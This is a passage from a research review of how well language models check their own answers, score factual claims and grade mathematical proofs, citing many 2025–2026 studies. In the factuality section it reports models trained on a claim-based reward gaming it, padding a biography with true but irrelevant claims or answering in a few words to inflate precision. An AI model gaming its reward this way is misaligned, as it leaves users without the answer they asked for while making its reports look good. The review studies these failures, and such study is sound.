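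Song then added reviewers from other developers in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). GPT-5.4 had an F1 of about 32%, not significantly better than Claude's fresh review. The two models found partly different errors. In the first run, a mixed pair of reviews, one by each model, found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two fresh reviews by Claude. But on the 29 pieces for which all the reviews succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors, not significantly more than the 76 found by two GPT-5.4 reviews. The mixed pair may have beaten two Claude reviews mainly because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer.

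### Why models miss their own errors

The simplest explanation is ignorance. A model that wrongly associates *Frankenstein* with Percy Shelley will probably make the same association when it checks the answer. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, found strong evidence of this in six small open models that answered questions about medical images. In fresh sessions, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, compared with about 84% of their right ones. When they answered the questions again without seeing their first answers, they repeated the original error, or gave a compatible answer, in 79.0% of cases. (A judge labelled the answers by comparing them with a key, and a human expert agreed with it on 98 of 100.)

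Another explanation is that models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Tsui's experiments provide good evidence for this, because only the position of the error changed between the two versions, not the error itself or the model's knowledge. Tsui also got two small models to correct more errors by shifting their activations towards the pattern seen when the error came from a user. But moving a model's natural errors into a user's message led to few corrections, and Jin's models failed even in fresh sessions, where they had no earlier conversation to stay consistent with. Commitment to earlier text probably matters most for slips that a model could easily fix.

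A model may also favour its own output. All six models in Jin's study accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even though the prompt didn't identify which model had written them. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. This seems similar to QwQ's difficulty with its own puzzle reasoning and the extra leniency judges showed towards their own answers in VERDICTS.

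As with VERDICTS, much of this pattern could arise because the model doesn't know the answers, since its own errors are all on questions it got wrong. The adjustments for lenient checkers and convincing errors don't account for this.

If ignorance is the main problem, asking the model to judge again won't help much, but asking it an easier question might. Jin and colleagues' MirageCheck first has the model answer again without seeing its original answer. It then turns the disagreement between the answers into a narrow question about the image. The model answers this question in a fresh session, without seeing either earlier answer, and the result determines whether the original answer is kept.

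This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from about 73% to 40%, averaged over the five datasets, but it also reduced the share of right answers accepted from about 84% to 62%. Balanced accuracy improved from 0.56 to 0.61, but much of the drop in wrong answers accepted came from rejecting more answers, both right and wrong.

### From detecting errors to correcting them

How often a model detects its own errors can differ widely from how often it corrects them. In Li's study, Claude 3 Haiku detected only 15 of its 148 errors, yet it corrected 43 when Li asked it to verify its solution and fix any mistakes. GPT-3.5 detected 137 of its 168 errors and corrected 45. Claude probably fixed many of its errors just by working through the problem again.

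A revision can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted both kinds of change in 29 open models, using answer keys. If *a* is the model's initial accuracy, the change in accuracy is

(1 − *a*) × (share of wrong answers fixed) − *a* × (share of right answers overturned).

When Llama 3.1 70B revised its answers to yes-or-no questions about short passages, it fixed 35% of its wrong answers and overturned only 5.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points. This happened because 89% of its initial answers were right, so even a low rate of overturning them outweighed the corrections. With the same two rates and an initial accuracy of 60%, it would have gained about 11 points. A routine second pass therefore helps a strong model only if the model very rarely overturns right answers.

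The wording of the request also matters. Zhang tried five prompts with 11 models on the same questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least, while prompts that pushed harder for a change turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) similarly found that a model gave up more right answers when confronted with an argument it had written against its own answer than when nothing challenged it. A plain review left the answer unchanged in 95% of cases.

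Revision works much better when an answer is easier to check than to find. Stav and colleagues tested models on logic formulas, where the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that the formula is true. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% after one revision, and it overturned none of its right answers. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%.

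### Reasoning models

Reasoning models often check their work before answering. Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, so they recovered from errors in their own text about as well as from errors in a user's, and sometimes better. Training data probably explains much of the difference between these models and others. At least three-quarters of the examples in each ordinary training set contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while a typical example written by a reasoning model contained dozens. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76%.

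Models can also learn to check finished answers. Before training on self-verification, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 93% of its right answers to mathematics problems but also many wrong ones, according to *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026). The training made its verdicts more accurate, though it then accepted somewhat fewer right answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that such training helped small models check other models' solutions as well as their own.

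These improvements don't guarantee that a reasoning model will recognise the errors in its final answers. The reasoning models QwQ 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught very few. One likely reason is that a model that checks its work as it goes has already removed the errors it finds easy to spot, so another check by the same model will tend to miss the ones that remain.

Most results on newer models measure how revision changes the accuracy of their answers. Stav and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro improved from 80.9% to 82.3% on open-ended reasoning problems, correcting 1.8% of all answers and spoiling 0.4%. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 34.2% to 35.4% on expert-level multiple-choice questions. It corrected many wrong answers but also overturned 27% of the right ones.

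A detailed self-critique is also poor evidence that a model has good judgement. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, tried to match answers to authors of different ages, then explained their reasoning after being told the correct matches. The older GPT-4o gave the most self-critical explanations, 68 of 114 containing a word such as "stereotype", but it was also the model most influenced by age stereotypes.

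## Do claim-by-claim factuality scores match human fact-checkers?

A paragraph-long answer is rarely all true or all false, so researchers often score it claim by claim. When the evidence comes from the open web, these scores match human fact-checkers about as well as two fact-checkers match each other. That is a low standard, because kappa between people was only 0.30 in one recent study and 0.50 in another. Agreement tends to be higher when the judge and the people check claims against a supplied document.

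### From an answer to a score

Suppose a model writes: "Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*. She was born in London in 1797. The novel, a gripping read, came out in 1820." A claim-by-claim checker first splits this into single statements. It then adds any missing context, so "she was born in London" becomes "Mary Shelley was born in London". Next it drops anything that evidence couldn't settle, such as the opinion that the novel is gripping. It searches a fixed source such as Wikipedia, or the web, for evidence on each remaining claim, and a judge labels the claim as supported or not. The score is the fraction of these claims labelled as supported.

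The answer above contains five statements:

1. Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*.
2. Mary Shelley was born in London.
3. Mary Shelley was born in 1797.
4. *Frankenstein* came out in 1820. (It came out in 1818.)
5. *Frankenstein* is a gripping read.

The score depends on what the extraction step does with them.

| Extraction | Supported claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all five statements | 3 of 5 | 60% |
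| Drops the opinion | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Drops the opinion and joins the birthplace and birth year into one claim | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Drops the opinion and lists the authorship claim twice in different words | 4 of 5 | 80% |

The answer and the evidence are the same in every row, and the judge makes no mistakes. Most human checks of these scores would miss the differences between rows, because people usually label claims that the software has already extracted. This tests the verdicts but not the choice of claims.

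### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore, published in 2023, made claim-by-claim scoring popular. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes how it works. One model splits a biography into claims. For each claim, the software retrieves five Wikipedia passages and asks another model whether the claim is true or false. Every claim has the same weight, and the method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim.

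FActScore's developers tested it on three AI systems' biographies of 183 subjects. Annotators corrected a list of claims drafted by InstructGPT, then checked each claim against Wikipedia. The developers reported that their best automatic scores were within about two points of the human ones. These are overall scores for each system, so they don't show how often the automatic and human labels agreed on single claims.

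Lage and Ostermann replaced the original closed models with open ones and compared the new scores with the same human labels.

| Who checked the claims | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's biographies | PerplexityAI's biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Gemma | 48.8% | 60.0% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3% | 56.7% | 62.5% |
| Qwen | 42.8% | 49.7% | 52.6% |
| Olmo | 67.1% | 78.4% | 82.4% |

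All four models ranked the three systems in the same order as human fact-checkers, even Olmo, whose scores were 11 to 25 points too high. Qwen's score for InstructGPT was almost exactly right, but its score for PerplexityAI was 19 points too low. The InstructGPT score was probably accurate only because Qwen's false acceptances and false rejections happened to cancel.

Google DeepMind's SAFE extended the method beyond biographies in 2024. It rewrites vague claims so that they make sense alone, removes those irrelevant to the question, and searches Google for evidence. Its developers reported that SAFE agreed with crowdworkers on 72% of about 16,000 claims, and argued that SAFE was usually right when the two disagreed.

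VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims. It reads the surrounding sentences when extracting each claim, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step. It has no relevance check because its developers found that SAFE's check removed many verifiable claims. VeriScore is now a common choice for scoring long answers, and two studies from 2026 compared its verdicts with human ones.

### Agreement on single claims

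Checking claims is easiest when the judge is given the evidence. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, label claims from biographies. The model received the subject's Wikipedia page and instructions to reject any claim that the page didn't clearly support. Two graduate students labelled 200 of the same claims. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of them and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%.

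By this measure the judge could replace either student. But the students disagreed on 27% of the claims, and the judge was bound to match one of them each time, which raises its agreement rates. It agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, so all three gave the same label on about 63%, or (76.5 + 77.0 − 27.0)/2. The students agreed with each other on 73% of the claims, and the judge contradicted them on about 13% of those.

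Chen and colleagues don't report kappa or the share of claims with support. If the students each found support for half of the claims, their 73% agreement would give a kappa of 0.46. If they each found support for three-quarters, kappa would be only 0.28.

Checking claims against the open web is harder, since people must also decide which pages to believe. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, took 958 claims from paragraphs that two models had written about scientific concepts. Each of five broad fields had two annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in that field, who first decided whether each claim was worth checking and then whether it was factual. They could consult a survey paper on the concept and the snippets that VeriScore had found on the web.

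Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, used VeriScore to evaluate five training methods meant to make models more accurate. To check VeriScore, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. They used only the search results provided and could answer that the evidence didn't settle a claim, which counted as unsupported.

| Study | Tool | Agreement between people | Agreement between tool and people |
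|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Ahmad and colleagues | VeriScore | 72%, kappa 0.30 | 69%, kappa 0.27 |
| Abu Ahmad and colleagues | OpenFActScore | 72%, kappa 0.30 | 61%, kappa 0.05 |
| Amatya and colleagues | VeriScore | 78%, kappa 0.50 | 80% and 75%, kappa 0.58 and 0.49 |

VeriScore did about as well as a second person in both studies. In the science study, though, the annotators relied mainly on VeriScore's own snippets, which may have raised its agreement with the annotators. OpenFActScore checked claims against only the survey paper, and a single paper can easily omit a true claim, so its poor result may be due more to limited evidence than to faulty reasoning.

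The science annotators' disagreements also limit how much their labels can be used to judge VeriScore. Their kappa was 0.57 in the life sciences but 0.06 in the arts and humanities, where they still agreed on 73% of claims. They also often disagreed about whether a claim was worth checking (kappa 0.29). With labels this inconsistent, VeriScore's kappa of 0.27 could reflect either poor fact-checking or an ill-defined task.

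The audit by Amatya and colleagues is more informative about the kind of mistakes VeriScore makes. On claims where both annotators agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. (These are probably the easier claims, so the figure isn't comparable with the 78% agreement between the annotators.) The annotators agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so its scores are likely to be too low.

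The untrained model's biographies contained an average of 27.6 claims, and VeriScore found support for 12.0 of them, or 43%. If the audit's error rates applied to all of these claims, the true share with support would be roughly 62% (0.43 × 0.97 + 0.57 × 0.35). The real correction may well be smaller or larger, because the audit sampled equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims and the calculation leaves out claims on which the annotators disagreed.

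### Unstable, repeated and irrelevant claims

Amatya and colleagues also ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, and it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Differences in wording needn't change a score, but a few merged or missing claims can, as the *Frankenstein* example shows.

Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 sampled items VeriScore extracted were not claims. VeriScore extracted bare song titles from an answer about the singer Mindy Smith and marked them as supported. It extracted both "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" from another biography, and counted both.

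Irrelevant claims are a bigger problem because a model can learn to produce them. One of the five training methods rewarded a model mainly for the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the trained model replied that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. The reply scored 0.93. True but irrelevant claims appeared in roughly two-fifths of the biographies from every model that answered at length, including the untrained one.

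A filter like SAFE's can remove such claims. Filtering lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on more general instructions. However, where the two annotators agreed about relevance, they confirmed only 55% of the filter's removals, so the true effect is smaller. The annotators also confirmed 99% of the claims the filter kept, so it is much better at recognising relevant claims than irrelevant ones.

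The basic score has another weakness, which is that it rewards saying very little. One training method produced a model that answered in a few words, with 0.6 claims per biography on average. It had the highest share of supported claims of any model in the comparison. To prevent this, SAFE and VeriScore report a measure called F1@K, which also requires a minimum amount of supported content. If an answer has *T* claims and *S* of them have support, then

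precision = *S*/*T*, recall = min(1, *S*/*K*),

and F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. *K* is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for recall.

F1@K depends on *K*, which researchers have to choose. An answer with 12 supported claims out of 28 has a precision of 0.43. With *K* = 20, its recall is 0.60 and its F1@K is 0.50. With *K* = 10, its recall is 1 and its F1@K is 0.60. VeriScore sets *K* to the median number of claims across all the answers being compared, so adding a model that makes many claims can raise *K* and lower every other model's score.

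Scoring methods also need a rule for answers with no checkable claims. Amatya and colleagues found that, on general instructions, the model that answered in a few words scored 10% when such answers counted as zero and 78% when they were excluded. Both conventions are reasonable, so one paper could report 10% and another 78% for the same model.

### When the evidence is missing

VeriScore scores a true claim the same as a false one if it finds no evidence for it, so the score depends heavily on which source it searches. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biography claims against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, using the same judge. Scores fell by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web pages had supported. Two of the retrained models, which had scored below the untrained model,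 now scored above it. Changing the source affected the scores more than any training method did.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built *JSFactCheckBench*, a Japanese benchmark that separates false claims from unsettled ones. They started from 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Eleven models gave 170 answers, and a small model extracted 1,913 claims from them. For each claim, the team searched the web and kept up to ten pages from 1,397 trusted domains, including government, university, company and newspaper sites. Three professional annotators then marked the claim as supported, refuted or not settled by the evidence, as of a stated date. The work cost about $7.50 per claim.

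The annotators found that 929 claims were supported, 250 were false and 559 were unsettled, while the remaining 175 couldn't be true or false. If a scorer counts unsettled claims as unsupported, as VeriScore does, 53% of the claims pass, compared with 79% if it leaves them out. This difference comes from how the scorer treats unsettled claims, not from disagreement about any claim. Empty searches don't explain it either, since only two claims had no pages to check.

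Two more annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three labels matched for 94% of them. These annotators saw the passage used to decide the original label, so the result shows that people draw the same conclusion from a given passage, but not that they would have found the same passage.

Niwa and colleagues then tested six models on the 1,738 claims labelled supported, refuted or unsettled, varying how much evidence each model saw. The scores below are macro-F1 over the three labels, and random guessing would score 0.313.

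| Model | No evidence | The deciding passage | The page it came from | Extracts from up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.444 | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.458 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.463 | 0.695 | 0.670 | 0.622 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.485 | 0.752 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.490 | 0.724 | 0.629 | 0.581 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.549 | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.705 |

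Without evidence, even the two commercial models did poorly, which fits the earlier finding that judges need either the answer or a source. Every model did better when given the passage that settled the claim, and their scores were then within 0.08 of one another. When the models had to find the relevant material in several pages, the gap between the best and worst tripled to 0.25. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 did almost as well with ten pages as with one, while Llama-3.1-Swallow did little better than with no evidence.

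A validation study that gives the judge the right passage will therefore make a weak fact-checker look nearly as good as a strong one. Even the ten-page test is easier than real use, because one of the extracts always contained the passage the annotators had based their verdict on, which a system that does its own searching may never find.

The benchmark also gives some support for checking claims without showing the model the answer they came from. All four open models did much worse when they saw the original question and the full answer along with the claim. LLM-jp-4's score with the deciding passage fell from 0.741 to 0.370, and it marked 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%. It was told to use the answer only to work out what the claim referred to, but it seems to have treated the answer as evidence. The two commercial models' scores fell far less.

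### Claims that answer the question

A reader who asks whether ambulances in Japan are free cares more about the answer to that question than about the emergency phone number, but counting every claim equally gives both the same weight. Niwa and colleagues had annotators mark which claims answered the question directly. Only a quarter did, and most of the rest gave related information.

All six models were less accurate on the claims that answered the question. The table shows their accuracy when they had the page with the evidence.

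| Model | All claims | Claims that answer the question | Related claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 64.8% | 56.3% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 74.1% | 69.7% | 75.4% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 74.1% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 69.9% | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.1% | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 67.0% | 77.0% |

The gap was statistically significant for Sonnet 5, Mistral-Nemo-Ja and Llama-3.1-Swallow, but not for the other three models. The mix of supported, refuted and unsettled labels was nearly the same in both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap. The gap may exist because the questions came from misinformation, so the direct answers dealt with what people had got wrong, while the surrounding detail was often uncontroversial. It might be smaller on ordinary questions.

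Overall accuracy can mislead someone choosing a fact-checker. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, but it was significantly worse than GPT-5.1 on the most important claims.

### Checking against a supplied document

When the task comes with a document, nobody has to search the web or decide which sites to trust. The judge then measures faithfulness to the document rather than factual correctness.

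Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DocScope*, report some of the highest agreement on single claims. In their benchmark, a model must answer questions about long PDF files and give page references and the facts it relied on. A judge then decides whether the evidence the model cited supports each fact that human annotators listed as necessary for the answer. Five judges agreed with the majority of human annotators on 91% to 95% of the facts, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.88.

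The annotators agreed less with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure like kappa that allows for more than two raters) of 0.61. The judges probably look better partly because the researchers compared them with the majority label, which reduces the effect of individual annotators' mistakes. The task is also easier than checking a document directly, since the judge reads only text and compares the model's statements with facts that people have already picked out.

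The best judge, Qwen3.6-Plus, cost about a fifteenth as much per question as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so price was a poor guide to quality here. Its kappa dropped from 0.88 to 0.83 when it labelled several facts in one request, which is cheaper and is how the benchmark produces its main results. A judge validated one claim at a time will probably be somewhat less accurate when it labels claims in batches.

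Judges are less reliable when the document is a long, rambling transcript. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (Sood, Gardiner and Condell, 2026) used an open model, Qwen2.5-72B, to split meeting summaries into facts and grade them. Two annotators relabelled 741 of the model's decisions from 30 meetings, including design projects, academic discussions and parliamentary debates. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.79 to 0.84. The model agreed with them at 0.71 to 0.76 for completeness, but only 0.57 to 0.63 for faithfulness and conciseness.

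The judge also erred mostly by accepting facts it should have rejected. These made up 87% to 94% of the cases in which the annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge. Sood and colleagues therefore treat the judge's scores as upper limits. Human faithfulness labels contain errors too, but two annotators who agree this closely are unlikely to have made the same mistake often enough to explain this pattern.

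This is the opposite of VeriScore's tendency to reject too many claims. The difference may arise because VeriScore checks claims against a handful of search results, which may not mention a true detail, whereas a long transcript nearly always contains something that resembles the claim. Applying the same correction to all claim-by-claim judges would therefore make some of them worse.

Judges with the same evidence can also err in opposite directions. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, three judges compared claims from AI video search with the transcripts and descriptions of the videos cited for them. The study's two annotators agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled. GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 82% of that annotator's 102 claims, and Grok 4.1 Fast on 80%. But in 12 of its 18 errors, GPT-5.2 rejected a claim the annotator had accepted, while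 in 14 of its 20, Grok accepted a claim the annotator had rejected.

Across all 11,943 claims in the audit, the estimated share that the cited video didn't support ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on how strict the judge was. A reader who saw only one judge's result could conclude either that the search system was fairly dependable or that it misused its sources almost one time in five.

### Planted errors

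Researchers can avoid some problems with human labels by deliberately adding errors to correct answers, so they know which of two answers contains more errors without asking anyone to judge. In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues did this with answers to 100 questions that people had typed into Google.

For each question, a model paraphrased the correct answer. The software then picked out the most important details, such as names and dates, and divided them into four groups. It changed one group at a time, keeping the earlier errors in each new version. In one example about American independence, the date of the Declaration changes from 4 July 1776 to 5 August 1776, and the year later changes to 1781. In the last version, the colonies gain independence from Spain. This process produced 500 answers at five levels of accuracy.

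A good factuality score should fall each time an answer is damaged further. Gharsallah and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, where −1 means the scores fall in exactly the right order. Judges that scored the whole answer did quite well: Llama 3.3 70B reached −0.86, and Prometheus 2, a small model trained specifically for grading, reached −0.70. A claim-by-claim method from RAGAS, a widely used set of evaluation tools, tracked the damage better than these judges. The method splits both the answer and the reference answer into claims and checks each set against the other.

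The result supports splitting answers into claims, though the test suits that approach. The planted errors change separate details, which claim-by-claim comparison is designed to find, and the method had a correct reference answer to check against. It didn't have to search for evidence or handle true details that the reference left out, which is where VeriScore seems to lose most of its accuracy.

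Tests that use planted errors still need human judgement, because someone has to confirm that the damage is realistic and gets steadily worse. Two evaluators compared the software's damaged answers with a human expert's versions for 20 of the questions. They had no clear joint preference in 82.5% of the comparisons, which suggests that the software damaged the answers about as well as the expert did. But the evaluators' choices agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.11).

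## Do judges grade mathematical proofs as experts do?

The best judges agree with experts on whether a competition proof is correct almost as often as experts agree with each other. They are less reliable at giving partial credit. In a large test on university mathematics, even one of the strongest judges passed 38% of the proofs that experts had failed.

### Why a proof is harder to grade than an answer

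Claim-by-claim scoring doesn't suit proofs, because each step depends on earlier ones. A single false step can invalidate a proof even if every other statement is true.

A correct final answer doesn't settle the matter either. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, give an example from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The problem asks for every strictly increasing function *g* on the real numbers that takes every real value and satisfies

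*g*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*(*x*) + 20*x*.

The model tried functions of the form *g*(*x*) = *ax* + *b*. Substituting gives *a*² = *a* + 20 and *ab* = 0, so *a* is 5 (the other root, −4, gives a decreasing function) and *b* is 0. It then gave *g*(*x*) = 5*x* as the only solution. The answer is correct, but the proof doesn't rule out functions of other forms, so o3 would earn few or no points in a competition.

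Most of the proof consists of ruling out other functions. One way is to start from any positive number and apply *g* repeatedly, forwards and backwards. Every term is positive, because *g*(0) = 0 and *g* is increasing. Each term equals the previous one plus 20 times the one before that, so the *n*th term has the form *A*·5ⁿ + *B*·(−4)ⁿ. Going backwards, the second part shrinks more slowly than the first and keeps changing sign, so the terms can't all be positive unless *B* is 0. Therefore *g*(*x*) = 5*x* for positive *x*, and the same argument works for negative *x*.

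Some models often reach correct final answers through faulty proofs. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had experts check the proofs behind correct final answers. Requiring a valid proof lowered o3's score by almost 30% but Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 8%. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model was stuck, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

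Checking only the final answer is much easier than grading a proof. When Luong et al. had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare 800 final answers with a key, it agreed with people on 791.

### How a 0–7 marking scheme works

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) marks each solution out of 7, using a scheme written for each problem. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes such a scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) that asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a root that isn't a real number.

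| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to a simpler case | 1 |
| Show that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position | 2 |
| Deduce that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots | 2 |

The scheme also limits a solution that stops after the second step to 3 points and one with a flawed proof of the last step to 5, and it deducts 1 point for a minor gap. Graders still have to decide whether a gap is minor and how to credit a valid proof that uses a different approach.

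Ma's team applied such schemes to 435 proofs by three models. A model drafted the schemes, and five experts with competition experience marked the proofs. More than one expert marked 41% of the proofs, and their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. The team then tested six judges with different supporting material. The table shows how much higher or lower than the experts five of these judges marked on average.

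| Judge | Problem and proof only | With a reference solution | With a marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Every judge graded too generously when given neither a marking scheme nor a reference solution, and the marking scheme corrected this far better than the reference solution did. A reference solution shows one way to solve the problem, but not how many marks to deduct for a missing step. Part of the marking scheme's benefit comes from the design of the test, since the experts graded with the same schemes.

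With both aids, o3's average mark almost exactly matched the experts' average because marks that were too high offset marks that were too low. Its marks were still typically off by nearly a point, and it came within a point of the experts on 76.5% of the proofs.

### A grader that ranks models well

Luong and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 basic and 30 advanced proof problems. Experts marked solutions by 14 public models. The team also built ProofAutoGrader, which has Gemini 2.5 Pro mark a solution using the problem, a reference solution and marking guidelines. The models' average marks from the grader correlated with those from the experts at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

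Each of those averages covers 30 problems, so errors on single proofs can cancel out. The scores experts gave the models on the advanced set also ranged from 3% to 66%, and even a rough grader can separate models that far apart. Across 170 of the team's internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

Luong's team also compared the grader with the experts on all 840 solutions, in a confusion matrix with four grades: correct (7 points), almost correct (6), partial (1) and incorrect (0). The most common disagreement was over whether a solution was incorrect or partial, which barely affects an average because the two grades are only one point apart.

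Other mistakes were more serious. The grader tended to mark too high and sometimes missed basic errors of logic. For example, it missed the error in a solution that showed A ≥ B and A ≥ C, then concluded that B ≥ C. It could also be too harsh on unusual solutions. An expert gave 6 points to one whose main lemma left out a condition that was easy to supply, but the grader marked the whole solution wrong.

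For these reasons, Luong and colleagues used expert marks for all their main results, and they recommend that the grader supplement, rather than replace, human checking of individual proofs. A harder test, using 1,000 solutions spread evenly over the four grades, supports their caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right grade only 44.3% of the time, and o3, the best model, did so 54.0% of the time. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The judges had no reference solution or guidelines in this test, so the low figures reflect missing material as well as the difficulty of grading single proofs.

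### Deciding whether a proof is correct

Judges do better when they only have to pass or fail a proof. The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six models, mostly of high-school competition problems. Its 13 human graders had competed in the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it. Two of them independently graded about a tenth of the proofs, and their verdicts matched on 90.4% of these. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 89.3%, or 90.8% with a majority vote over five attempts.

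Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that models judge proofs about as well as people do. That is plausible, but the human figure comes from a different set of proofs, and a sample of 292 leaves an uncertainty of about 3.5 points either way. A judge that marked every proof as incorrect would have scored 64%, slightly more than GPT-4.1's 61.4%.

The agreement figures also give a rough idea of how often each grader is wrong. If each person mislabels a share *p* of the proofs, and their mistakes are independent, two people will agree on

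(1 − *p*)² + *p*²

of them. Agreement of 90.4% then means that *p* is about 5%, and the same reasoning puts GPT-5's error rate at about 6%. Both estimates are too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see. This is likely, because most disagreements between people arose when one of them overlooked an error.

Showing GPT-5 the official solution made no real difference (89.0%), although reference answers help judges much more on short questions. With a proof, the judge still has to follow the argument, because a flawed proof can reach the right conclusion and a valid one can differ from the official solution.

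Three of the four models that graded their own proofs were less accurate on them than on other models' proofs, which fits the general evidence on self-critique.

| Judge | Accuracy on its own proofs | Accuracy on each other model's proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 80.6% to 91.6% |
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 83.1% to 86.9% |
| o3 | 76.9% | 84.8% to 87.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.4% | 79.1% to 81.9% |

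Gemini graded 91.6% of o3's proofs correctly, so they weren't unusually hard to grade. But each figure is based on only some of the 292 proofs, so chance could explain the smaller differences.

### University mathematics

Gonzalez, Bandavpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, found that judges were much more lenient on harder material. They collected five models' proofs for 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. They passed 67.7% of them, with a pass defined as 0.9 or more. Seven judges then graded the same proofs, using rubrics that the experts had refined.

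| Judge | Proofs passed | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |

(The two approximate rates follow from the other figures in their rows and the experts' pass rate.)

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It wrongly passed about 13% of all the proofs and wrongly failed about 8%. GPT-5.2 Pro judged individual proofs more accurately, and its scores correlated at 0.69 with the experts'.

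The judges' bias varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama's average score was 0.36 above the experts', while in complex analysis DeepSeek-V3's was 0.14 below. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judges reward combinatorial arguments that merely look rigorous, and penalise complex analysis proofs for skipping standard steps that experts allow a writer to omit. The mix of correct and incorrect proofs probably also explains part of the difference. Models often failed at combinatorics, which gave lenient judges many wrong proofs to pass. In complex analysis most of the models' proofs were correct, so most of the mistakes a judge could make were false rejections.

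Unlike the Open Proof Corpus, this study found almost no tendency for judges to favour models from their own family after adjusting for proof quality.

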